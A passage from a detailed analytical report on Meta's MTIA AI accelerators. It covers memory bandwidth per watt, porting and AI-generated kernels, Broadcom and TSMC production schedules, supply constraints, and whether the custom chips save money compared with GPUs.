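Part of that 4.5-fold increase comes from an MTIA 500 module drawing more than twice as much power as an MTIA 300. For an order measured in gigawatts, bandwidth per watt matters more than bandwidth per module. The last column of the table is again calculated for a one-gigawatt site that needs 1.5 to 2 times the power of its accelerator modules. An exabyte is a billion gigabytes.

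| Chip | Bandwidth per watt of module power | HBM capacity per kilowatt of module power | Total bandwidth of a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 7.6 GB/s | 270 GB | 3.8–5.1 exabytes/s |
| MTIA 400 | 7.7 GB/s | 240 GB | 3.8–5.1 exabytes/s |
| MTIA 450 | 13.1 GB/s | 206 GB | 6.6–8.8 exabytes/s |
| MTIA 500 | 16.2 GB/s | 226–301 GB | 8.1–10.8 exabytes/s |

The MTIA 400 barely improves on the MTIA 300 by this measure. Meta used most of the additional power for arithmetic, which helps with training and with reading long documents but does little for a chatbot's replies, apart from the savings from 4-bit weights. The large improvement comes with the MTIA 450, and the MTIA 500 adds another 24%. A gigawatt of MTIA 500 chips would have 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of a gigawatt of MTIA 400 chips. Meta could therefore generate considerably more text with the same electricity if it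 installs much of the first phase late.

Capacity per kilowatt falls until the MTIA 450. A gigawatt of those chips would hold about 14% fewer conversations than a gigawatt of MTIA 400 chips, though it could serve each one twice as fast. The lower capacity would matter most for services with very long conversations.

### Making GPU software run on MTIA

This bandwidth helps only with models that the chip can run. Developers build most AI models in PyTorch, a free software library that began at Meta. A PyTorch model is a series of operators, such as "multiply these tables" or "sort this list", and each operator needs a kernel, a small program written for the particular chip. PyTorch's full library has more than 540 operators, according to *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026). GPUs have had kernels for these operators for years, but a new chip starts with none.

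GPU kernels do not run unchanged on MTIA because the chips work differently. On a GPU, thousands of threads each process their own piece of data, while the hardware decides which threads to run next and keeps recently used data nearby. An MTIA kernel sends the specialized units commands that each cover a whole block of numbers. It also has to manage the local memory and order the commands so that the units wait as little as possible.

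One missing kernel can keep a whole model off the chip. *KernelEvolve* (2026), a paper from Meta, reports that the company's ad-ranking models use more than 200 operators to prepare their input data. If the chip lacks kernels for some of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers. For one production model, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay, when the total allowance was under 100 milliseconds.

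Meta's main approach is to let developers keep writing ordinary PyTorch, which compilers translate into instructions for MTIA. Meta promises that enabling a model takes "no MTIA-specific rewrites". That promise holds best for models made of standard operators. Developers also write their own kernels to speed up important steps, and those kernels are harder to move to a different chip.

Many of these kernels are written in Triton, a language designed for GPUs in which programmers describe operations on blocks of numbers and leave most of the hardware details to a compiler. Zhu and colleagues built a new Triton compiler for the MTIA 200 and extended the language slightly to give programmers direct control over the chip's special features. They then moved 16 GPU kernels to the chip. Eleven worked without changes and were fast enough for their purpose. Of the other five, two needed minor changes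 to how they calculated memory addresses, and one was too inaccurate. The most complex kernels needed new optimizations for MTIA.

The team also found that some kernels produced wrong results on MTIA. These kernels skipped certain values without specifying what should take their place. Some GPU compilers filled the gaps with zeros, so nobody had noticed the omission. On MTIA, the gaps contained whatever was already in memory.

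By the second quarter of 2025, Meta was using Triton kernels on the MTIA 200 in about 60 types of model, where they accounted for half of the layers. Triton kernels for multiplying matrices reached more than 80% of the chip's theoretical limit, about as good as expert C++ code. In one recommendation model, kernels generated by PyTorch's compiler were 31% faster than the handwritten ones they replaced, but the whole model handled only 4% more queries a second because those kernels took up a small part of its running time.

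Meta has also begun using AI to write the kernels. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) presents TritorX, a system that aims for correct kernels rather than fast ones. A language model receives the official description of an operator and three worked examples, then writes a kernel. A checking program rejects code that breaks the rules, for instance by calling another PyTorch operator to do the work. The system then compiles the kernel, runs it on a real MTIA chip and compares the output with that of an ordinary processor. If any step fails, the model gets the error report and tries again, up to 15 times in each of three runs.

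TritorX produced kernels for 481 of 568 operators, or 84.7%, that passed all of their tests, which numbered more than 20,000 in total. That result combines many runs with different settings; the better of the two language models reached 72% in a single run. The researchers had excluded another 61 operators, mostly because MTIA could not support them or the team could not easily test them. Counting those as failures would lower coverage to 76%. In trials with four complete models, TritorX supplied kernels for 80% to 87% of the operators each model needed. Engineers would still need kernels for the rest before any of the four could run entirely on MTIA.

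KernelEvolve, a later system, also searches for fast kernels. A language model writes many versions of a kernel, and the system scores each one by its speed relative to code from PyTorch's own compiler. Versions that give wrong answers score zero. Because MTIA is proprietary, language models have little public text about it to learn from, so KernelEvolve supplies them with notes on the hardware. It solved all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test of kernel writing. It also produced correct kernels for 160 operators on each of three platforms, Nvidia's, AMD's and Meta's.

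In Meta's applications, the kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. The 17-fold gain was on MTIA, for one step in training a model. The team also reports that the system cut development time from weeks to hours. The speed-ups are relative to PyTorch's standard code, which can be much slower than expert-written code, especially on a new chip. They are also gains for single operations, and a whole model may gain much less, as the 31% and 4% in Zhu and colleagues' test show.

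Meta will need new versions of most of this software for each new chip. The KernelEvolve team says that hardware changes every 12 to 18 months already make old optimizations obsolete. Meta wants to release an MTIA chip about every six months. TritorX can start writing kernels before a chip is built. In a single run on a simulator of a future MTIA generation, it produced working kernels for 73.1% of the operators. Hammond and colleagues passed the failures on to the engineers designing the chip and its compiler.

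## Who designs and makes the chips, and how far has production come?

Meta decides what an MTIA chip should do, Broadcom helps turn the design into something a factory can produce, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, makes the chips. Meta planned to start producing the MTIA 400 in September 2026, but as of early December, neither Meta nor Broadcom appears to have confirmed that production had begun. By September, Meta had samples of the MTIA 450 and was still designing the MTIA 500, which will probably arrive too late for the first gigawatt.

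### What each company does

Meta's engineers find which calculations take up most of the time in the company's own models, then decide how many processing elements a chip needs, how much memory it should have and how fast its links must be. Yee Jiun Song, a Meta vice president of engineering, said in March 2026, "We can cut out things that we don't need" (Griffin and Ludlow, *Meta preparing to deploy four new homegrown chips to handle AI*).

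Meta has had to buy some of its design talent. It offered $800 million for FuriosaAI, a South Korean chip startup, but was turned down. It then acquired Rivos, a California startup, along with more than 400 employees. Song said his team typically takes two years to bring a chip from design to production. To release one every six months, the team must have about four in progress at any time.

Broadcom contributes what it calls its XPU platform, a set of ready-made circuits and engineering services that each customer builds a chip around. The most valuable circuits move data on and off the chip. A SerDes (serializer/deserializer), for example, turns many slow parallel signals into one fast stream and back. It has to work despite noise and signal loss in the wire. Few companies can design a good one, and a customer that designs only its own chips would have trouble recovering the cost of developing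 it.

On a typical XPU, Broadcom's engineers also do the physical design. They place billions of transistors, route the wires between them and check that every signal arrives on time. They also design the package, which has to hold the compute chiplets, network chiplets and memory stacks close together without overheating. Meta and Broadcom have not published exactly how they divide the work on MTIA, and the division may change from one generation to the next.

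TSMC then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, layer by layer. Griffin and Ludlow reported that taking a chip from design to manufacturing can cost billions of dollars. Fixing a serious mistake is expensive and takes months because TSMC has to make new masks, the patterned plates it prints from, and process new wafers.

Other companies supply the parts around the accelerator, including HBM from memory makers. Arm, a British company whose processor designs are in most phones, is working with Meta on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the rest of a server. Meta (2026) announced in March that the two would develop several generations of CPUs, starting with the Arm AGI CPU. This work doesn't make Arm a competitor to Broadcom for the MTIA design.

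### Why Broadcom also earns money on the network

Broadcom sells equipment for links at three distances: within a group of accelerators, across a data center and between sites.

The scale-up links within a group need the most capacity. Each of the 72 MTIA 400 chips in a group can send 1.2 terabytes (9.6 terabits) a second to the others, so the whole group can send about 691 terabits a second. Broadcom's Tomahawk Ultra, an Ethernet switch chip for this kind of work, handles 51.2 terabits a second, so a group would need at least 14. If the first gigawatt consisted of 5,800 to 7,700 groups, as estimated earlier for a whole site, Meta would need roughly 81,000 to 108,000 switch chips for scale-up alone. A switch chip with twice the capacity, such as the Tomahawk 6, would halve that number.

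Scale-out links join the groups into a cluster. Each MTIA 400 has only 100 gigabytes a second for this, or 57.6 terabits a second for a group, slightly more than one Tomahawk Ultra can carry. Large clusters also need more layers of switches to connect the first ones to each other. Copper cables only work over a few meters at these speeds, so most scale-out links use optical fiber, with a laser at each end and a signal processor that corrects distortion. Broadcom makes both the lasers and the signal processors. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its semiconductor business, said in September that the company had expanded its laser factories in 2026 and would expand them significantly over the next two years (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

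Links between sites let a company use several data centers for one job when no single site has enough power, but delay limits which jobs can be split this way. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so 100 kilometers adds 500 microseconds each way. Bland and colleagues measured delays of under 6 microseconds on the MTIA 300's fastest paths. Engineers can divide some training jobs so that the sites exchange results only occasionally. Generating a chatbot's reply is less suited to long links because it requires an exchange at every layer of the model, and it doesn't need them because a group of 72 chips can hold the whole model. Most of Broadcom's network sales from the first gigawatt should therefore come from the two shorter distances.

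Meta has moved the network interface, which prepares data for the cable, into its own chip. Most AI servers have the interface on a separate card, but *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) describes interface chiplets inside the accelerator's package. Meta therefore does not have to buy the cards, though it still needs switches and optics at the other end of the cable.

Custom accelerators made up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter that ended on 2 August, Millward reported. Most of the rest comes from networking, so for every $100 of accelerators, Broadcom sold at most about $37 of network equipment. Tan expects sales of both to grow equally fast over the next few years. The ratio covers all of Broadcom's customers, and the ratio for Meta could be quite different.

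Kawwas also said that customers use the newer Tomahawk switches with GPUs as well as XPUs. Broadcom can therefore earn money from Meta's data centers even when Meta uses AMD or Nvidia chips in them, although Nvidia also sells switches.

### Iris, Arke and Astrid from April to December

News reports often refer to the MTIA chips by code name. Griffin and Ludlow, who interviewed Song for Bloomberg when Meta announced the roadmap, matched three of the names to model numbers and confirmed that Astrid is the MTIA 500.

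| Chip | Code name | Stage in September 2026 | Expected in data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | None reported | In production and in use | Already there |
| MTIA 400 | Iris | Production planned to start | No date published |
| MTIA 450 | Arke | First 12 samples under test | First half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Astrid | Design about a month from completion | End of 2027 |

The first news of Iris after the April agreement came on 9 July, when Reuters published *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026), a report on an internal Meta memo. According to the memo, testing Iris had taken only six weeks and found no major issues, and Meta planned to start manufacturing it in September. The reporters saw this as a good sign for a program that had "floundered" for more than half a decade.

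The successful tests were probably not new, since Meta had said in March that Iris had completed lab testing, though the memo may describe a later round. The production date was more important, because it put about six months between the end of lab testing and the start of volume manufacturing, even though the tests had gone well.

On 2 September, Tan told analysts that Broadcom expected "production shipments" of an MTIA accelerator for inference and recommendation (Wheatley, 2026, *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips*). In March he had said that Broadcom was already shipping to Meta. He was most likely referring to the MTIA 300 or to early units, and volume shipments of Iris had probably not begun by September.

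Meta received the first 12 Arke chips from TSMC on 1 September, according to *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* (Abdullahi, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Their performance was within 2% to 3% of Meta's simulations, and engineers immediately ran Meta's own models and models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on them. That is a good result for new silicon, since a serious design error would probably have shown up at once. But Meta cannot learn from 12 chips what share of TSMC's output will work, or how often the chips will fail after months in a hot server.

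Song said that Arke still needed months of debugging and optimization. He also gave Meta's most specific public schedule so far. According to 杨's 15 September summary for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*, Meta had committed to deploying more than one gigawatt of its own chips over the next 12 months. Song expected the pace to increase after that unless the AI market or demand collapsed.

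The amount matches the April commitment, so Song was probably describing the first phase. If so, the target date is about September 2027, which Meta and Broadcom did not give in April. On that schedule, the first gigawatt would consist mostly of Iris and Arke, perhaps with some MTIA 300s, because Astrid should reach data centers only at the end of 2027. Meta would not get Astrid's higher memory bandwidth per watt until the second phase.

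The schedule is demanding. A one-gigawatt site would hold an estimated 420,000 to 560,000 Iris chips, so Meta would have to install 35,000 to 47,000 a month if it spread the work evenly over a year. TSMC needs several months to turn blank wafers into packaged chips, so a production run that began in September would deliver few chips before the end of 2026. If large deliveries start in January, Meta has to install about 50,000 to 65,000 chips a month. That monthly number falls as Arke arrives, because each Arke chip uses more power.

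Arke's schedule leaves little room for problems. In March, Song expected Arke early in 2027 and Astrid six months later. By September, he expected Arke in the first half of 2027 and Astrid at the end of the year. Those dates still fit the March roadmap, which scheduled both chips for 2027, but they fall at the later end of it. If Arke also took six weeks to test and then six months to enter production, volume manufacturing would begin around mid-April 2027, and Meta could install only a small number of chips by the end of June. Meta may be trying to shorten that wait by overlapping testing with the move to production, as Song said that TSMC was increasing output while debugging continued.

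Little definite news followed in October and November. Astrid's design should have been complete by about mid-October, but Meta does not appear to have announced that either. This silence is only weak evidence of a delay, since chip companies seldom announce the day a factory starts work. Broadcom is due to report its next results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026), and analysts can then ask Tan whether the MTIA shipments he expected have started.

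### The "first 2nm AI compute accelerator"

In April, Broadcom said that its work for Meta included the "first 2nm AI compute accelerator". Process names once referred to the size of a feature on the chip, but "2-nanometer" is now a label for a generation of technology, and no important part of the transistor is that small. The new generation is still an improvement. TSMC advertises that its first 2-nanometer process uses 25% to 30% less power than an improved version of its 3-nanometer process at the same speed, or runs 10% to 15% faster at the same power. Lower power use is very valuable to Meta, which measures its chip orders in gigawatts. The label usually applies only to the compute chiplets, because memory and network circuits gain less from a newer process.

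Broadcom did not say which MTIA chip it meant. It can't be the MTIA 300, because that chip's compute chiplet uses a 3-nanometer process. Iris is unlikely, since it had finished lab tests by March 2026 and TSMC had begun volume production at 2 nanometers only a few months earlier. The chip is probably Arke, Astrid or a later one.

Sohail, in *Meta has tasked MediaTek to develop 2nm chip for AI inference*, cites a report in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DigiTimes that a 2-nanometer chip called Arke is expected to enter mass production in the first half of 2027. TBPN Digest's *Meta expands AI chip roadmap with new ARC project on TSMC 2nm* (2025) gives the same process and date for a chip called ARC, which is probably the same project under a different spelling.

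Meta's published specifications fit Astrid better as the 2-nanometer chip. A switch from 3 to 2 nanometers should have brought a clear improvement in efficiency, and Astrid does 18% more 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Iris, while Arke does no more than Iris. However, Arke also has twice the memory bandwidth of Iris, and moving that much data takes power, which could hide the gain from a better process. The specifications are therefore inconclusive, but Meta could settle the question by naming the process for each chip.

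Broadcom's claim that the chip will be "first" may not hold for all AI chips. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use a 3-nanometer process, but AMD said in January 2026 that its MI455X GPU would contain 2-nanometer chiplets and that it planned to ship the GPU in the second half of the year. Arke existed only as a dozen samples in September and will not be in data centers before 2027. If AMD kept to its schedule, it beat Meta to market, and Meta may even have received AMD's 2-nanometer chips before its own, because its six-gigawatt order begins with the same family of GPUs. Broadcom could still be right if it meant custom accelerators, since AMD sells the MI455X to many customers, or if it meant the first design rather than the first product on sale.

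### MediaTek's part

Both reports of a 2-nanometer Arke link the chip to MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, rather than to Broadcom. Sohail reported that Meta had assigned MediaTek to develop the chip, but TBPN Digest described MediaTek as the favorite for a design contract that Meta had not yet awarded.

Accounts of Song's September interview name Broadcom as Meta's design partner and do not mention MediaTek, but they describe the MTIA program in general and do not say that Broadcom worked on Arke. Meta may have changed its mind after the early reports, or Broadcom and MediaTek may each have designed part of the chip. Liu still called MediaTek a clear partner of Meta's in July 2026, so MediaTek probably has some role in Meta's chips, even if it is not involved in Arke.

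If MediaTek is the main designer of Arke, Broadcom's 2-nanometer chip must be a different one, and Arke may not count toward the gigawatt that Meta promised to develop with Broadcom. In that case, Broadcom would also earn much less from Meta in 2027, apart from networking. Song's 12-month target covers all of Meta's own chips, so Meta could meet it and still fall short of the April commitment. The evidence for Broadcom is somewhat stronger because it comes from a recent interview with the executive in charge, while the evidence for MediaTek comes from older reports from unnamed sources.

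### What could delay the chips

TSMC is the first possible bottleneck. Nvidia, AMD, Google and most other designers of advanced AI chips rely on its factories and book capacity long in advance. Meta is competing with much larger buyers, some of which are also Broadcom customers. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, spoke in September of enabling more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

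Packaging also limits production. The chiplets and memory stacks sit side by side on a base that carries thousands of fine wires between them, and the larger the base, the fewer a factory can make at once. This will matter more for Astrid, which has four compute chiplets and up to 512 gigabytes of memory. The base sits on a substrate, a layered board that connects the package to the rest of the server. Substrates are also scarce, but Tan expects a facility in Singapore to ease the shortage somewhat in Broadcom's 2027 financial year, which began in November 2026.

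Memory may be the tightest limit. Each Iris chip needs eight stacks of HBM, so a gigawatt of them would need between 3.4 and 4.5 million stacks. The stacks go into the same package as the compute chiplets, so an accelerator can't be finished if one is missing. Servers also need ordinary memory and flash storage, which were also in short supply in 2026. Paul and colleagues reported that the shortage had led Apple and others to raise prices.

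Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, Millward reported, so Meta has to secure its own. The July memo lists multi-year agreements with Samsung for memory chips, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for optical fiber. Those contracts should protect Meta better than buying at short notice would. But the memo does not say how much of the Samsung memory is HBM, or how much will go to MTIA rather than Meta's other servers.

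Meta also needs data center space for the chips. According to the memo, as reported in Pakistan Today's *Meta to begin production of in house AI chip in September* (2026), Meta had added one gigawatt of computing capacity in the first half of 2026 and expected to add another 5.5 gigawatts by the end of the year. These figures cover every kind of chip. To add 5.5 gigawatts in six months, Meta would have to install equipment more than five times as fast as it had in the first half, and MTIA racks would compete with GPUs for electricians, network engineers and finished halls. The three newer MTIA chips share a rack design, which helps a little because Meta can prepare a hall before it knows which of them will arrive.

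Meta might also change its plans. Its most ambitious chip, Olympus, was supposed to train models as well as run them. TBPN Digest reported that it had been delayed from late 2027 to the first half of 2028. In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had dropped the chip after struggling to design it. Song confirmed in September that Meta had canceled it, partly because of its cost. Olympus is not part of the first gigawatt, and canceling it may have freed engineers for Arke and Astrid. But it was prominent on Meta's roadmap for at least several months, and Meta's plans for the later gigawatts depend on chips that are just as far from production as Olympus was.

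### Broadcom's forecasts and Meta's share of them

Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August, 86% more than a year earlier. It forecast AI revenue of about $58 billion for its 2026 financial year, $115 billion for 2027 and $230 billion for 2028.

Some analysts had hoped for more, and Tan's answer matters for Meta's timetable. "We can ship significantly more," he said, but he was not sure that customers could install the chips on time. He cited the memory shortage and delays in building data-center shells, the outer structures that must be finished before anyone can fit power and cooling. Tan was confident that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors over the next two years, close to the sum of its forecasts for 2027 and 2028, but he added that customers might not have deployed all 30 gigawatts by then.

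Tan has a reason to blame other companies' data centers for a forecast that disappointed investors, and Broadcom has its own supply problems with substrates. Still, a supplier gains little by telling the market that its customers may not be ready. His remark also means that Broadcom's sales are an unreliable measure of Meta's progress, because Broadcom can record revenue for accelerators that then sit in a warehouse for months until memory, network equipment or a building is ready.

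If the $350 billion is for the 30 gigawatts, Broadcom expects an average of about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. MTIA could bring in more or less, depending on how much of the design and network Broadcom supplies. Meta's first gigawatt would be about a thirtieth of the total, which makes Meta a fairly small customer for now. Meta paid Broadcom $2.3 billion in 2025, about as much as Broadcom took in each week in the summer of 2026.

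Tan was much less specific about Meta than about other customers. He forecast annual processor sales to Google in the tens of billions of dollars, Wheatley reported. Thuener said that a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic was already under way, with $35 billion of financing in place. In September, Tan gave neither an amount nor a date for Meta. His only public indication of volume is still his March forecast of multiple gigawatts "in 2027 and beyond". Song's schedule accounts for a little over one gigawatt by September 2027. To add a second gigawatt before the end of that year, Meta would have to install chips several times as fast in the last few months, just as it introduces Astrid.

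Liu's industry sources were more optimistic and thought Meta's purchases of AI chips for its data centers could soon catch up with Google's or Amazon's. Their estimate may well include chips from several partners, so Meta's purchases could grow that much without Broadcom getting most of the orders.

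## Are Meta's own chips cheaper, and why does it still buy others?

Meta's chips have been cheaper than GPUs for running recommendation models, by its own measurements. Coburn and colleagues reported in 2025 that the MTIA 200 lowered total cost of ownership by an average of 44%. Meta does not appear to have published a comparable figure for large language models, which will be the main work of the MTIA 400, 450 and 500. Meta still buys GPUs because MTIA cannot do all of its work and because it wants far more computing power than one gigawatt of custom chips can supply.

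### The case for a custom chip

A custom chip lets Meta avoid the profit that Nvidia or AMD adds to the price of a GPU. It also suits a large, steady workload and leaves out circuits that Meta's models don't need.

The workload is large but less predictable than this argument assumes. Coburn and colleagues spent eight months adapting one of Meta's five most important recommendation models to the MTIA 200. Meanwhile, other engineers kept improving the model, and the arithmetic it needed for each item rose from 140 million to 940 million operations. Meta also adopted new types of model after it had fixed the chip's design. The MTIA 200 could handle these changes, largely because its general-purpose cores could do work that the specialized units did badly.

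It was too slow for chatbots, which became popular after Meta had designed it. In a test with Llama 2 7B, a small language model, the chip failed to meet the requirement of one token every 60 milliseconds. The model's seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the chip's main memory delivers 205 gigabytes a second. By a rough calculation, reading the weights once, as each token requires, therefore takes about 68 milliseconds. Meta responds to such surprises by releasing a new chip every six months, but each one still takes about two years to develop.

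Custom chips save Meta some, but not all, of the profit margin it pays on GPUs. Suppose a GPU costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If a custom chip costs the same to make and the design partner keeps half of the selling price, Meta pays $20,000. It saves half the price of the GPU, rather than the three-quarters it would save by paying only the production cost. Broadcom's actual margin on MTIA is not public. Hock Tan, who has a commercial interest in custom chips, has told investors that they can outperform GPUs at half the cost, according to Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*.

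A chip designed for one customer can still include unneeded circuits. The MTIA 200 can skip half the multiplications in a table if two of every four weights are zero, which could double its speed. Meta seldom uses this feature because it makes many of its recommendation models less accurate. The chip can also compress weights, but this works poorly with the 16-bit numbers that most of the models use. Like a GPU maker, Meta had to guess which features its future models would need, though it had better information about its own plans.

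### What Meta measured on the MTIA 200

Coburn and colleagues compared two servers of the same basic design, one with 24 MTIA 200 chips and the other with eight GPUs. Their total performance was about equal. Meta put both in the same data center regions and split live user traffic between them. It then compared advertising revenue, response times, error rates and prediction accuracy to check that the cheaper server worked equally well.

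The team published results for nine production models, relative to an unnamed GPU. The third column of the table follows from the second.

| Operations per item ranked (millions) | Work per dollar of total cost (GPU = 1) | Saving for the same work | Work per watt (GPU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.02 | 50% | 1.21 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 34% | 0.91 |
| 57 | 1.53 | 35% | 0.90 |
| 91 | 1.68 | 40% | 1.01 |
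| 105 | 2.10 | 52% | 1.20 |
| 480 | 1.80 | 44% | 1.06 |
| 600 | 1.33 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 940 | 1.70 | 41% | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 1.38 | 28% | 0.83 |

MTIA was cheaper for all nine models. The unweighted average saving is 39%, so Meta's reported 44% must either cover additional models or be weighted toward those that use the most chips.

The last column matters more for an order measured in gigawatts. On average, the MTIA 200 did almost exactly as much work per watt as the GPU, and for four of the models it did less. A gigawatt of MTIA 200 chips would therefore have done no more work than a gigawatt of those GPUs. The saving came from cheaper hardware, not lower electricity use. Coburn and colleagues explain that GPU makers have spent much longer reducing power consumption.

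The savings also took a lot of engineering. The model that Meta spent eight months adapting at first did only half as much work per dollar on Meta's chip as on the GPU, and by the end did 1.8 times as much. (The table, which evidently includes the same model, gives 1.7.) Engineers merged steps, rewrote kernels and reordered the chip's jobs. They also rejected a proposed change to the model that would have cut the chip's throughput by 90%, and found another way to get a similar improvement in accuracy. Meta can spend this much engineering time on the models that earn the most. It has many smaller ones that nobody has time to optimize by hand, and relies on automatic tuning for those.

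Other problems appeared only in production. The MTIA 200's memory has no built-in error correction, and Meta had hoped to manage without it. Meta found memory errors in 24% of the first 1,700 servers it checked. Some errors would have corrupted recommendations badly enough to threaten revenue, so Meta turned on a slower form of correction in the chip's memory controller, which reduced throughput by 10% to 15%. The published savings already account for this loss.

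Later, about 1% of servers in a stress test lost contact with an MTIA chip because several components were each waiting for another to finish. A similar fault affected about 0.1% of production servers running certain models, and Meta fixed it with a firmware update. Because Meta owned the design, it had more faults to find but could fix them faster. It installed 23 firmware updates across its MTIA chips in 2024, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from other companies.

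With experience in production, Meta also ran the chips 23% faster than planned, and after six months it cut the power budgeted for each rack by nearly 40%. A similar cut for the MTIA 400 would let a gigawatt supply up to two-thirds more racks than the initial power budget allowed. The MTIA 400 may not achieve that, because much of the earlier reduction came from software improvements and from spreading work over many small chips.

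All these results come from Meta, which has an interest in showing that its chip program works. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because Meta doesn't sell the chips. Meta gave ratios without the underlying prices and did not say whether total cost included designing the chip. MTIA would also look better if the baseline GPU was old or expensive. However, Meta moved models that earn a large share of its advertising revenue to the MTIA 200, which it probably wouldn't have done if the chip had performed badly.

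### Whether the savings carry over to newer chips

The evidence for the MTIA 300 is weaker. At Hot Chips in August 2026, Meta said that the chip matched GPUs in training recommendation models at a "competitive TCO", according to ServeTheHome's live notes. That is a more modest claim than 44% cheaper, and could mean that the costs were about the same. Meta also reported a speed-up of more than 1.8 times in both halves of training, the forward pass that makes predictions and the backward pass that works out how to correct them. It is unclear how that fits with only matching GPUs, though the speed-up may apply only to certain operations.

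The GPU in Meta's Hot Chips comparison was probably Nvidia's H100. ServeTheHome's notes do not name it, but Bland and colleagues compare the MTIA 300 with the H100. The MTIA 300 exchanged data faster when at least 16 accelerators took part or when messages were larger than 16 megabytes. The team attributes this to the MTIA 300's larger groups of linked chips and 2.2 times higher bandwidth within a group. The H100 was usually faster for small messages. Chatbots send many of these, which puts the MTIA 300 at a disadvantage for running them, though Meta did not build it for that purpose.

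Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022 and has since released two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Meta is buying both. A chip that beats an H100 in 2026 may still cost more per unit of work than a Rubin GPU. The MTIA 450 and 500 will have to compete with whatever Nvidia and AMD sell in 2027.

The 44% saving is also a poor guide to the MTIA 400 and its successors because Meta has given up two of the MTIA 200's advantages. Meta originally avoided HBM to save money and power, but the new chips need a lot of it. The MTIA 200 was also small, which helped because Meta has to keep capacity in reserve for peaks in user traffic, and less of that reserve is idle with small chips. Coburn and colleagues found that work per dollar relative to GPUs was 5% to 90% better in live use than in offline tests, partly for this reason. The MTIA 400 uses 14 times as much power as the MTIA 200, so Meta can no longer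 divide capacity as finely.

The newer chips could still be cheaper than GPUs, because Meta avoids the GPU maker's margin and designed the MTIA 450 and 500 around the memory bandwidth that text generation needs. But recommendation models and language models put such different demands on a chip that success with one is weak evidence of success with the other. To show a saving, Meta would need to run the same language model on an MTIA 450 and a current GPU, with the same limit on response time, and publish the cost per million tokens.

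### The $8.5 billion estimate

In the best-known estimate of future savings, Bank of America analysts expect Meta to save about $8.5 billion in 2027 by using its own chips instead of buying from others, Duprey reported. They assume that Meta will add 5 to 6 gigawatts of its own capacity that year for about $200 billion, that chips will account for 60% of the cost, and that MTIA is about 40% cheaper than the alternatives.

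Multiplying these assumptions gives a saving of $48 billion (40% of 60% of $200 billion), not $8.5 billion as Duprey wrote. The bank must also have assumed that MTIA would replace only part of the GPUs. A saving of $8.5 billion implies replacing GPUs worth about 18% of the chip budget, or 0.9 to 1.1 gigawatts. That is about the size of the first phase of the Broadcom deal, so the analysts probably assumed that Meta would install the whole first gigawatt in 2027.

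The estimate's arithmetic is therefore reasonable, but the 40% saving it assumes is untested. That figure is close to the saving Meta measured for recommendation models, but most of the chips in the first gigawatt will be better suited to generating text. If the true figure were 20%, Meta would save about $4.3 billion. A delay would also push some of the saving into 2028, and Meta's schedule has little slack.

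Design costs, which can reach billions of dollars per chip, could use up much of the remaining savings, unless the bank's 40% estimate already includes them. If each of the four generations from the MTIA 300 to the 500 cost $2 billion to design, Meta would have to recover $8 billion. The bank's assumptions imply savings of $8 billion to $9.6 billion per gigawatt, so Meta would break even after roughly the first gigawatt. If its chips were 20% cheaper, it would need about two gigawatts, and if they were 10% cheaper, three to four.

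The design cost is the same whether Meta installs one gigawatt of chips or five, so a program that barely pays for itself at one gigawatt could be very profitable at five. This helps explain why Meta talks about multiple gigawatts. For the same reason, Meta would lose money on a chip it designed and then hardly used, which has happened before.

### The chips that Meta dropped

Meta began work on its first accelerator in 2020 and planned to introduce it widely in 2022. Rijo's *Explaining MTIA* (2026) reports that Meta scrapped that rollout after the chip missed internal targets, ordered Nvidia GPUs and redesigned several data centers to suit them, so the failure cost much more than the design. The scrapped chip was probably the one Meta presented in 2023 as the first MTIA. TechInsights' *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders* called the chip's performance mediocre, saying it was good on small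 recommendation models but worse than the alternatives on large ones.

Meta had already tried a specialized accelerator from Intel, the NNP-I. It used the chip heavily for a time but soon replaced it with GPUs, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The GPUs could handle more kinds of model.

After reports in February 2026 that Meta had dropped Olympus, many people in the industry thought the whole program was finished. SemiAnalysis also criticized Meta's purchase of the chip startup Rivos, on which it says Meta spent more than $2.5 billion. It reported that few people in Meta's chip division fully understood the reason for the deal, and that managers created projects and hired staff to justify their large budgets. If this is right, Meta is spending more on development than it needs to, and the break-even point is further away.

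The March roadmap and the April commitment with Broadcom show that Meta still intended to build its own accelerators, but Olympus had also been on a roadmap. The hundreds of thousands of Meta chips already in service are better evidence than plans. Rijo reported that the MTIA 200 reached 16 data center regions less than nine months after the first samples.

Meta has therefore done well with chips for recommendation models and poorly with more ambitious ones. The chips in the first gigawatt are between the two in ambition. Generating text with a large model is new for MTIA, but it is easier than training one because it needs less arithmetic and fewer chips working together. The plan is also more cautious than the one for Olympus because it does not depend on using the new chips for training.

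### What Meta buys from other companies

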